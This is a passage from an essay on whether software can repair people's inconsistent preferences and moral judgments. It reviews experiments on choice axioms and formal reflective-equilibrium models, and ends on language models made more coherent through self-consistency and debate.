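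People might select a rule, or change their choices to fit it, just because researchers showed it to them. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires choices to form a cycle. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%. When they violated an opposite they had selected, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and gave it up in 35%. In the 22 cases that involved the opposite of transitivity, nobody changed their choices to fit it.

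Selecting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a person can sincerely want to be consistent and still give answers no more consistent than anyone else's.

Leaving a violation in place is weak evidence that someone wants to keep it. Dominance was the most popular axiom and the one people corrected least. Few people would knowingly choose a gamble with a lower chance of a larger prize, so many who kept that choice probably didn't understand why it was worse. Others may have been tired. In a second version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, so they selected more rules and had more violations to review. They left 33% of violations unresolved at the first opportunity for each axiom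 and 65% at the last.

### Do people correct violations of every axiom?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and obtained the same figures. Then, for each person who had selected a rule and violated it, they calculated the share of violations that the person corrected by changing their choices. This gave each person equal weight, however many violations they had. They compared the share for each axiom with the share for its opposite, and it was clearly higher for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

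For some of the other four, there is too little data to show much. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but only 5% of participants had selected its opposite, so there was hardly anything to compare that rate with. There were only 22 violations of branch independence and 8 of its opposite.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. Of these, 75% selected the axiom and 25% selected its opposite. When people's choices violated independence, they changed them to fit it in 31% of cases, and the rate was the same for violations of its opposite. These corrections could therefore reflect a willingness to go along with any rule on the screen.

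Participants who reasoned less carefully also corrected their choices more often. They all took a test of whether they check answers that seem obvious but are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If understanding the axiom led people to accept it, the careful reasoners should have corrected their choices most often. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner than people who gave up the axiom, after 28 seconds rather than 41. These are only correlations, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fast corrections might instead show a strong preference for the axiom.

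Bayle and colleagues also ran a new preregistered online experiment with 451 people, which covered only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. Online participants were probably less attentive. Of the 451, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both, although the two contradict each other. A designer could not assume from these results that most people want a program to correct their violations of this axiom.

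The transitivity result still rests on the 41 violations in the original experiment, and some of the questions were easy. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of them, one gamble was clearly better than the others in both its average payoff and its worst outcomes. A cycle among such gambles is probably a slip, which people readily correct. The job candidate's cycle is different because she has a reason for each of her three comparisons.

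### Arguing about Savage's axiom

Savage violated an axiom called the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, that event should make no difference to which one a person prefers. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems like Allais's, showed them arguments about their choices, and let them choose again. Violations persisted even after people had read the case for the axiom. The experiment had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse have recently repeated it in two larger studies with real payments. They gave people an argument against whatever they had chosen, and Bayle and colleagues report that violations again persisted.

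Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting the axiom. They also suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, including independence. These explanations are in tension, since someone who has not recognised a violation has not decided to keep it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, people gave up independence in 16% of cases and left 47% unresolved. These results fit confusion or indifference at least as well as rejection.

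A further difficulty with using arguments as a test is that the researcher has to write them, and one side's argument may be better written. In another experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, but in the Allais problem most of them made choices that fitted the axiom.

### Showing people two of their own answers

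An experiment can show people only their own answers, without giving them rules or arguments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and presented the same choice in several formats. One format showed an investment as two gambles in a row, and another showed only the final amounts and their probabilities.

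When a student gave different answers in two formats, the software displayed both and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. She could then keep both answers, change one, or change both. If her answers formed a cycle, the software asked her to rank the options in it or tick a box to decline. Of the 275 students invited to a second session two to four weeks later, 237 came back and repeated the whole procedure.

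These 237 students revised their answers in 46% of the cases where their answers in two formats conflicted. The software also asked them to reconsider some pairs of answers that already agreed, and they revised only 1.9% of those. When their preferences formed a cycle, they agreed to rank the options 73% of the time. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, the number of cycles fell from 38% of the possible maximum to 5%.

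The students didn't come to follow every axiom more closely. Under one axiom, options and outcomes that are no longer possible should not affect a choice. Students violated it about 14% of the time both at the start and at the end. This makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the researchers by being consistent, although Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wording may have encouraged consistency. In the software, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers recommend using "and" instead.

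The request for a ranking put more pressure on the students, because they could keep a cycle only by refusing to rank the options. Before choosing, the students had read about a game-show winner with cyclic preferences among three prizes, and more than half said they could imagine feeling this way about some choices. Yet most of them ranked the options when asked. Among those who refused, 46% said they didn't know which option they preferred, 14% said ranking was extremely hard, and 15% said the options were equally good. So most refusals seem to have come from uncertainty, and few from a considered attachment to the cycle.

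The students also gave reasons for their revisions. In 46% of cases they said that they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences better. But someone whose wants have changed has not necessarily discovered what she wanted before. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants similarly said that the choices that violated the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to follow the rule. In such a case the axiom helps an undecided person make up her mind, which may be useful to her but does not correct an error.

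Benjamin and colleagues compared the students' answers across the two sessions to check whether revision only produced arbitrary new preferences, which would probably differ from one session to the next. The students' first answers matched across sessions 68% of the time, and their final answers matched 72% of the time. The increase is small but too large to be chance, and it suggests that the students were moving towards somewhat more stable preferences.

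The students removed most of their contradictions, but Benjamin and colleagues were surprised to find no support for the idea that they revised towards the answers they had given in simpler formats. Nor did the students' initial answers in any one format closely match their final answers in that format. A designer who hoped to learn a repair rule from such data and then stop asking people could therefore not have reproduced these revisions with one obvious rule, which is to always trust the answer to the simplest question.

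### A reason to keep a cycle

So far the experiments have given people little reason to prefer a cycle. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that people may violate transitivity and other axioms in order to avoid regret. One of their examples has three gambles that depend on the same random draw, with payoffs in euros:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
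|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose someone chooses between two of these gambles at a time. After the draw she will know what the other gamble would have paid. She minds most when it would have paid many times what she received, so in each pair she avoids the gamble with the worse possible regret:

| Pair | Worst regret if she takes the first | Worst regret if she takes the second | Her choice |
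|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 5 instead of 14 (2.8 times as much) | 14 instead of 24 (1.7 times) | Q |
| Q or R | 3 instead of 9 (3 times) | 9 instead of 14 (1.6 times) | R |
| R or P | 9 instead of 24 (2.7 times) | 5 instead of 9 (1.8 times) | P |

She chooses Q over P, R over Q, and P over R, which is a cycle. She has not misread any payoff, and she applies the same rule every time. According to Herweg and colleagues, 21% of the 100 people in a 1991 experiment made the same choices when the amounts were halved and given in pounds. Regret would also explain the direction of most of the cycles Birnbaum found.

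A money pump would still work on her, so avoiding regret could cost her money. But reversing any of the three choices would expose her to the regret she was trying to avoid in that pair. An algorithm given only the three comparisons can't take this into account.

Herweg and colleagues used gambles like these in a new version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, with 237 people at the University of Bonn. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, and left out the opposite rules. They called the axioms "choice assistants". Their displays showed which payoffs would occur together. In the last stage, everyone reviewed all their relevant choices for each axiom, whether or not they had selected the axiom or followed it.

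For anyone who had violated an axiom in her original choices, they classified the outcome as follows:

| Her final choices | She selects the axiom at the end | She does not select it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the axiom | Mistake | Unclear |
| Violate the axiom | Unclear | Intentional |

Pairing each of the 237 people with each of the four axioms gives 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person never violated the axiom. In another 25%, the violation was clearly a mistake or clearly intentional, and the remaining 16% were unclear. Of the clear violations, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations were significantly more common than mistakes for every axiom except dominance, where the two were about equal.

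Herweg and colleagues also classified participants, counting someone as an intentional violator only if all her violations were intentional and applying an equally strict rule to people who made mistakes. This left more than half of the participants unclassified. Of the rest, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. These intentional violators made up less than a quarter of all 237 participants.

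It is also unclear how many of the intentional violations had anything to do with regret. Herweg and colleagues gave the same gambles to another 112 people in a format that listed each gamble's payoffs and probabilities separately. These people could not see which payoffs would occur together, so they could not have followed the reasoning in the table above. Yet 83% of their clear violations of transitivity were intentional, compared with 73% in the main experiment. As Herweg and colleagues say, this is evidence that their main result is robust, but it also suggests that many people had some other reason for violating transitivity, or no particular reason.

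### Why the experiments disagree

When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants violated transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of cases and gave up the axiom in 5%. If we leave out the unresolved cases, about 93% of these violations were mistakes, compared with 27% for Herweg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted each violation separately, while Herweg and colleagues counted each person once per axiom.

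Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers included. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had selected the axiom in the first place. Someone who rejected transitivity from the start, violated it, and would happily have done so again never appears in their figures on revision. Humphrey and Kruse object to this because such a person is the clearest example of an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues tested how much it matters by removing from their own data everyone who had not selected the axiom at the start:

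| Axiom | Intentional share of clear violations, everyone | Only people who first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The intentional share falls by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For transitivity, the share of mistakes rises from 27% to 57%, which closes a little under half of the gap with Nielsen and Rehbeck's result.

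Including everyone creates a different problem. Someone may decline to use a rule because she likes to choose for herself, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by selecting it. If she then violates the rule and clicks through the last stage without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues classify her violation as intentional. Of their 167 clear intentional violations, 118 came from people who had turned down the axiom at the start and never changed their minds. The other 49 came from people who had selected the axiom, saw what it implied for their choices, and gave it up. Those 49 cases, though fewer than the 73 clear mistakes, are much better evidence than the 118 that some people reject an axiom once they understand it.

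The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments. Absurd rules may make sensible ones look better. Without them, only 68% of people selected transitivity and 40% branch independence, compared with 83% and 82% in the original experiment. Benjamin and colleagues argue that an abstract rule appeals to people because it is simple, while the reasons for violating it are hard to see until they face a particular choice. The opposite rules don't correct for this, because they give nobody a good reason to reject the axiom.

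Nielsen and Rehbeck also told people that their choices were inconsistent with the rule and had them review each violation separately. Herweg and colleagues only stated what the assistant would have chosen, and showed all the choices for an axiom together, so that someone who had violated it twice could see the pattern. They changed all these features at once, along with most of the gambles, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

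The designer of a program that asks for the job candidate's verdict would face the same decisions. The program could ask whether she wants to follow transitivity, tell her that her three comparisons violate it, and offer to fix them. Or it could remind her that she chose A and B for their prestige and C for its pay, and ask whether she still stands by each comparison. Both versions leave the final decision to her, but judging by these experiments, she would be more likely to give up a comparison with the first.

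### Leaving out people who refuse

Researchers who measure the value of health already use software to repair people's answers. They ask people to rate health states, usually on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health), and average the ratings to compare the benefits of medical treatments. Sometimes a person rates a state with more impairment above one with less. *Toward Improved Methods for Measurement of Utility* (Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow, 2003) reports a study of 563 internet users that tested an automated procedure for correcting such answers.

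Errors appeared in 17% of ratings. People who had made only one or two errors had a 75% chance of repairing them, and those who did ended up with values similar to those of people who had made no apparent errors. This is good evidence that the repaired ratings were sensible. It also fits the results in Bonn, where dominance was the one of the four axioms that most people selected. The standard used to identify errors in the ratings is similar to dominance, since under both an option that is at least as good in every respect, and better in some, should come first.

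People who refused to repair their errors gave lower scores to the best state in the series and higher scores to the worst than others did, so they saw less difference between the two. Lenert and colleagues warn that including these people may bias estimates of average values.

Suppose 90 people value the best health state at 0.9 and the worst at 0.3, and another 10, who refuse to repair their answers, value them at 0.7 and 0.5. The average difference between the states is 0.56 if everyone counts and 0.6 without the 10. Leaving them out would therefore make a treatment that moves patients from the worst state to the best appear about 7% more valuable. A health service that weighs a treatment's value against its cost might fund this one only if the 10 were left out.

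Whether to exclude these people depends on why they refused. They may have been clicking at random. Random ratings average near the middle of the scale, which would explain the low scores for the best state and the high scores for the worst. If so, their answers contain no information about health, and excluding them makes the average more accurate.

But they may have thought the states were almost equally good. Someone who thinks so is more likely to put two states in the wrong order by accident, and she has less reason to correct the order, since it hardly matters to her. If researchers exclude people like her, they remove a real difference of opinion from the average and make the public seem to agree more than it does. Researchers can't tell her from someone who clicked at random by looking at the ratings alone. They could ask people why they refused, as Benjamin and colleagues did, and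 report the average both with and without them.

A program that repairs one person's preferences has to involve her. If the job candidate refuses to change any of her three comparisons, the program can either keep her cycle and tell her it has no best job to recommend, or choose a repair she has turned down.

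## Can reflective equilibrium be written as an algorithm?

The job candidate's three comparisons are only a small part of her evaluative standpoint. She also has general principles, such as that people should keep promises, and judgments about particular cases, such as that a friend was right to break one. Principles and judgments can conflict, just as comparisons can. Researchers have written programs that carry out simplified versions of reflective equilibrium, the method for resolving such conflicts, though philosophers usually describe it as something a person does by thinking. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, write that wide reflective equilibrium is not even meant to offer "quasi-algorithmic procedures" for moral decisions.

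### Thagard's network of constraints

The philosopher Paul Thagard gave an early computational version in *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000), which treats coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints. A program receives a set of elements, such as principles and judgments, and a list of constraints between pairs of them. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and the program satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and the program satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the program looks for the division into accepted and rejected elements that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

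Suppose a woman has to judge who should receive a donated kidney in three cases, each with two patients. In the first two, she favours the patient who would gain more years of life. In the third, she favours a parent of three young children, although the other patient would gain more years. She is considering the principle that the kidney should always go to the patient who would gain more years. This principle has positive constraints with her first two judgments and a negative constraint with the third.

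If all three constraints have a weight of 1, the program can satisfy them either by accepting the principle and rejecting her judgment about the parent, or by accepting only that judgment. Thagard's approach can break such ties by giving some elements extra weight of their own, as it does for observations in science. If each judgment has an extra weight below 1, the program rejects the one about the parent, but above 1 it accepts everything, despite the contradiction. No extra weight would make it keep her three judgments and reject the principle.

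Jonker and colleagues report that Yilmaz and colleagues later used Thagard's theory in work towards an artificial ethical adviser. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) object that neither model distinguishes a person's commitments from a theory about those commitments. Their own model represents the two separately.

### Scoring commitments and theories

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negation of each, and the inferences that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences on the list that she accepts, and she need not have a view on every one. She can never be committed to both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contain less obvious contradictions. A theory is a set of sentences from the same list, which serve as its principles. Unlike her commitments, a theory must be fully consistent. Its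 content is everything that follows from its principles.

The program gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores. Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments:

account = 1 − (P/n)²

where n is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations, and P is a total of penalties. Each commitment that the theory contradicts adds 1 to P, and so does each commitment that the theory leaves open. Each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on adds 0.3.

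Systematicity measures how much the theory implies with how few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content, including the principles themselves. A theory with no principles scores 0.

Faithfulness measures how much of the person's starting point survives:

faithfulness = 1 − (L/n)²

where L is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

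The achievement function, Z, combines the three scores:

Z = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness

The weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples.

The program then alternates between two steps. It holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. If several choices tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. It stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually, because Z never goes down and a finite list allows only finitely many combinations.

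The program may not end in the best available state, because it changes only one component at a time and can miss an improvement that would require changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define equilibrium by the result rather than the process. A state is a reflective equilibrium if no other state has a higher Z and the theory is consistent with the commitments. It is a full equilibrium if the theory also implies every commitment and nothing else.

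### The same judgments with different weights

The kidney example has four sentences, one for each judgment and one for the principle. The woman starts with her three judgments and no view on the principle. Three outcomes matter:

| Outcome | Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the principle and gives up her judgment about the parent | the principle | 1 | 1 | 15/16 |
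| She keeps her judgments and rejects the principle | her three judgments | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| She accepts the principle and keeps all her judgments | the principle | 15/16 | 1 | 1 |

In the first outcome, she has reversed one of her four initial commitments, so her faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or 15/16. In the second, her theory is just a list of three judgments that together imply four sentences, including the negation of the principle, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)², or 3/4. In the third, the theory contradicts one of her commitments, which lowers the score for account.

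The next table gives the value of Z for each outcome under three sets of weights, with the highest value in bold. No other combination of commitments and theory scores higher. Starting from her three judgments, the program reaches the best outcome in each row.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Gives up the judgment | Rejects the principle | Keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.994** | 0.863 | 0.978 |
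| 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.972 | **0.988** | 0.969 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.900 | **0.988** |

She starts with the same judgments in every row. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use, she gives up her judgment about the parent. If systematicity has very little weight, she rejects the principle. If account has a low weight, she accepts a contradiction, so by their definition she has no reflective equilibrium.

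The model also does not represent how strongly she holds each judgment. Beisbart and colleagues left this out to keep the model simple and say it would be easy to add. Without this information, the program would treat her judgment about the parent the same way whether it was her deepest conviction or a passing thought.

The list of sentences can matter even more than the weights. Suppose it also contained the refined principle that the kidney should go to the patient with more years to gain, unless the other patient has young children. This implies all three of her judgments, so a theory with this single principle would score 1 on everything, whatever the weights. Many people would find this the natural solution. But the program can adopt the refined principle only if the designer has put it on the list.

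A designer could not allow every possible sentence as a principle, because one long sentence stating the person's three verdicts would count as a single principle and score 1. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. Someone then has to decide before the program runs whether an exception for parents is a sensible refinement or a needless complication.

### Giving up judgments that nothing contradicts

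Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on an abstract topic with seven sentences, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. Sentence s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. In one case the initial commitments were s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 rules out s4. The program dropped s2 and adopted s1 as its only principle, since s1 implies the other three commitments. Two other starting points led to the same final state, so people who start with different commitments can end up in agreement.

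A fourth case is more troubling. The initial commitments were s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent with each other. Neither s1 nor s2 implies all of them, and the program changed them as follows:

1. It chose a theory with two principles, s2 and s3, which imply every initial commitment except s4.
2. It changed the commitments to match the theory, replacing s4 with its negation.
3. It removed s3 from the theory, because one principle is more systematic than two.
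4. It removed s3 from the commitments, because the theory no longer implied it.

A person who began with five consistent judgments would end up rejecting one of them and having no view on another, which nothing else she accepted had ever contradicted. Keeping all five and using them as her theory would score only 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the final state. This change is not repair in the sense of removing contradictions, because her original judgments had none.

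The last step was also decided by a small margin. It raised the weighted account score by about 0.007 and lowered the weighted faithfulness score by about 0.006. If the weight of faithfulness had been 0.12 instead of 0.10, with the weight of systematicity reduced to 0.53, s3 would have remained among the commitments.

At the first step, the theory with s2 and s3 as its principles tied with one that had s1 and s7, and the program chose between them at random. Choosing s1 and s7 would have led to a final state with s1 as its only principle. The two final states have the same Z, but they contradict each other about s1, s2, s4 and s6, and s5 is the only sentence that both accept.

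### What larger simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points on the same topic, with the same weights. It ended in a best available state 95% of the time. In another 500 runs, they kept the original four starting points and varied the weights at random, and the program ended in a best available state 88% of the time.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely. They generated 200 random sets of inferences among six to nine sentences, and used 20 starting points for each number of sentences and 36 combinations of weights. With four versions of the model, this made 576,000 setups. One version was the original, and another allowed a change of position on only one sentence at each step, which is closer to how people revise their opinions. The researchers followed all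 tied choices where they could.

| Result | Original search | One change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Final states that were the best available | 76% | 33% |
| Best available states that the program reached | 49% | 27% |
| Final states that were full equilibria | 9% | 5% |
| Final states with consistent commitments, from consistent starts | 96% | 96% |
| Final states with consistent commitments, from inconsistent starts | 46% | 45% |

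The original example seems to have been unusually favourable. At the two combinations of weights closest to the original ones, only 52% and 67% of runs ended in a best available state. The model also often failed to remove contradictions. More than half of the final states that came from inconsistent commitments were still inconsistent (last row), as were about half of the best available states among them. This happens because the model forbids contradictions in the theory but only discourages them in the commitments, so a high enough weight on faithfulness can preserve them. About half of all final states had consistent commitments when faithfulness had a weight of 0.8, compared with all of them when account had that weight.

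Random inferences may be a poor guide to real moral views, because people have usually noticed the more obvious contradictions in their views already. The lists were also very short. The original search has to consider every combination of accepting, rejecting or suspending judgment on the sentences. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of a well-known article about runaway trolleys, which would require considering about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. A program for realistic cases would therefore have to search in small steps, but the small-step version found the best states less often as the lists grew longer.

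In 62% of setups with the original scoring, several states tied for the highest Z, and the original program reached about three different final states per setup on average. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model in which every member of a community reaches an equilibrium, and found that the members rarely converge on just a few. A Humean constructivist would expect different people to reach different conclusions, but it is harder to explain how one person's standpoint can support several incompatible ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that one person might have more than one equilibrium and set the matter aside, describing the method as "a kind of psychology". If a program has to give the person an answer, its designer has to address the matter.

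Some of the results depend on squaring the penalties, and Freivogel and Cacean point out that Beisbart and colleagues give no reason for doing so. Without the squares, every best state is a full equilibrium if account has even slightly more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has slightly more, every best state preserves all the initial commitments, including any contradictions among them.

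### Which part of the score represents the person?

Faithfulness is the only one of the three scores that depends on what the person originally thought. Freivogel and Cacean did not run the model with zero weight on faithfulness, because every theory with a single principle would then be a best state, as long as the person accepted exactly what the principle implies. The woman with the kidney could end up with any principle on the list, including one that contradicted all her original judgments.

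The simulations show the same thing happening gradually. Freivogel and Cacean held the weight of account at 0.1 and shifted the remaining weight from faithfulness to systematicity. With faithfulness at 0.8, nearly every best state preserved all the initial commitments. With systematicity at 0.8, only 1% did, and the average number of equally good best states rose from 2 to 27. Giving more weight to systematicity therefore made the results less faithful to the person and less definite.

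Even faithfulness represents the person only as she was at the start. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for including it: initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and moving too far from them may change the subject. A Humean constructivist would give a somewhat different reason, that a person's reasons depend on what she values. If she changes her mind after thinking carefully, her new values are as much part of her standpoint as the old ones were. Some philosophers allow for this by giving initial judgments no priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche and undergoes a moral conversion. The model would count every judgment that person abandoned as a loss of faithfulness.

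Systematicity is a theorist's ideal. People have good reason to want systematic principles, because principles help them decide new cases and because someone who can't say why one case differs from another may find that prejudice explains her judgment. But philosophers such as Annette Baier have opposed the search for a systematic moral theory, and a thoughtful person might agree with them and settle each case on its own merits. Rawls himself once defined reflective equilibrium without mentioning principles, as the state in which "judgments at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection".

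The model would still penalise such a person. The account score falls as much when no principle implies a judgment as when the theory contradicts it, and listing her judgments as principles would lower her systematicity score. Neither of Street's two rules, about necessary means and contradictory reasons, requires her judgments to follow from a few principles. If she doesn't care about systematic principles, and nothing else she values gives her a reason to want them, then Humean constructivism provides no basis for saying she ought to give up a judgment to have them.

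Leaving out systematicity would not solve the problem. If account then had a much higher weight than faithfulness, the program would give up as few initial commitments as possible. This is minimal change again, and it often leaves ties. If the woman had initially accepted the principle as well as her three judgments, giving up the principle would reduce faithfulness as much as giving up the judgment about the parent.

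For someone who cares about systematic principles, the weight on systematicity could represent how much she cares. Beisbart and colleagues discuss three ways to set the weights: they could be the same for everyone, vary by topic, or be chosen by each person. The last suits Humean constructivism best, but Beisbart and colleagues warn that the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. Few people have an opinion on whether systematicity should count for 0.55 or 0.40, and someone who knew how the program worked could choose her weights to get the answer she wanted.

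The program's measure of systematicity is also poor, because it gives any theory with a single principle the highest possible score, whether that principle decides one case or all of them. Freivogel and Cacean compare several alternative measures against six requirements, such as giving a theory credit for implying more, and none meets all six. So even a person who valued systematic principles might not value what the program measures.

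In *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, Dellsén (2024) defines equilibrium without such weights. A person's judgments are her degrees of confidence in claims, from 0 to 1. She is in equilibrium if she accepts, or is prepared to accept, exactly what follows from the theory she finds most probable among those that are as comprehensive as possible. What she accepts in equilibrium is always consistent. A systematic theory has an advantage only if she considers it more probable because it is systematic, so this definition comes closer to relying on her own attitudes.

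Dellsén's account can still require the woman to accept something she thinks is probably false. Suppose she is 40% confident that the original principle is right and the parent should not get the kidney, 35% confident that the principle is wrong and the parent should get it, and 25% confident that the principle is wrong but the parent still should not get it. The first combination is the most probable, so she has to accept the principle, although she is 60% confident that it is wrong. Dellsén describes the end state but gives no procedure for reaching it. A program based on this account would also need her degrees of confidence in whole theories, which few people could supply.

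### Coherent results from bad judgments

An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that if someone starts with bad judgments, making those judgments coherent will not make them good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs a person is most confident of are also the most credible. The result might be only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. If the person holds this judgment calmly and sincerely, the standard method has to accept it as a starting point.

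Defenders usually reply that the justification comes from the process. A person who has considered all the relevant arguments and theories typically has a more credible view than one who has not, though some still end up with terrible views. This is a reasonable defence of wide reflective equilibrium, but it gives little support to the formal model, because Beisbart and colleagues model the narrow version. Background theories can enter their model only through the inferences that the designer supplies, and the program has no way to add new arguments.

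A Humean constructivist can reply more directly by denying Brandt's assumption that some standard outside the person's standpoint makes moral judgments more or less credible. A judgment can still be bad by the person's own standards if it rests on a factual mistake or conflicts with things she values more deeply. But on this view, if someone's whole standpoint supported killing at random and she had her facts right, she would have reason to do it, as Street accepts in Caligula's case. Critics like Kelly and McGrath could reply that this is a reason to reject constructivism, and no algorithm can settle that dispute.

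The constructivist's reply also applies only to a person's whole standpoint, while the program receives a short list of sentences. Suppose the woman also believes that doctors should never take a patient's family into account, but the designer left this off the list. The program might then preserve her judgment about the parent, although her own standpoint counts against it. The constructivist would have to call this list bad input because it omits a relevant part of her standpoint. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) criticise the existing formal models for representing people's beliefs too simply, and propose a method that uses language models instead, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*.

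## Can language models bring a person's judgments and principles into line?

The formal model of reflective equilibrium can use only the sentences and inferences its designer has listed. A language model doesn't need such a list, so it can take a person's judgments in her own words, suggest principles, and come up with cases to test them. If the woman deciding who should get the kidney described her three judgments to a chatbot, it might well propose the exception for parents of young children.

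Researchers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for three projects with language models: making a model's answers agree with each other, describing how a company trains its models, and helping a person revise her judgments. Only the third, when done by interviewing the person, addresses her evaluative standpoint. But the theory is most developed for models that revise their own answers, and researchers may be tempted to apply it to people.

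### Making a model's own answers agree

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium*, gave an early explanation of why language models contradict themselves. Suppose three authors write about who should receive a kidney:

| Author | It should go to the patient who would gain more years | Ana would gain more years | Ana should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
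| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |

Each author is consistent, but two out of three accept the principle, two accept the fact about Ana, and two reject the conclusion that follows. Betz and Richardson trained models on texts by simulated authors and found that the models combined the authors' views sentence by sentence in roughly this way, and so acquired contradictions that no author had. Further training on text the models had generated themselves, in a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, made their beliefs less incoherent. But the models reached an equilibrium for a mixture of authors, which need not match the one any single author would have reached.

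Qiu and colleagues offer a more general theory of why language models often become more accurate when they make their answers consistent with each other, even though nobody marks the answers. In debate, one method of this kind, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and keep revising their arguments in response to each other. Qiu and colleagues show that debate is a case of what they call coherence optimisation, and that several other methods are close to it.

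They measure the coherence of a set of answers, one for each question, by how well a chosen language model can predict them together:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂, given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃, given a₁ and a₂) + …

The chosen model, called the prior, supplies the probabilities. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, so it is never above zero. Values closer to zero mean more coherence.

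Their example concerns sauces. Suppose the prior gives these probabilities for what someone eats with burgers and fries (rounding very small probabilities to zero):

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayonnaise with fries** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup with fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Other sauce with fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

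Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question taken separately, with a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both questions is the most coherent pair of answers, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or about −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

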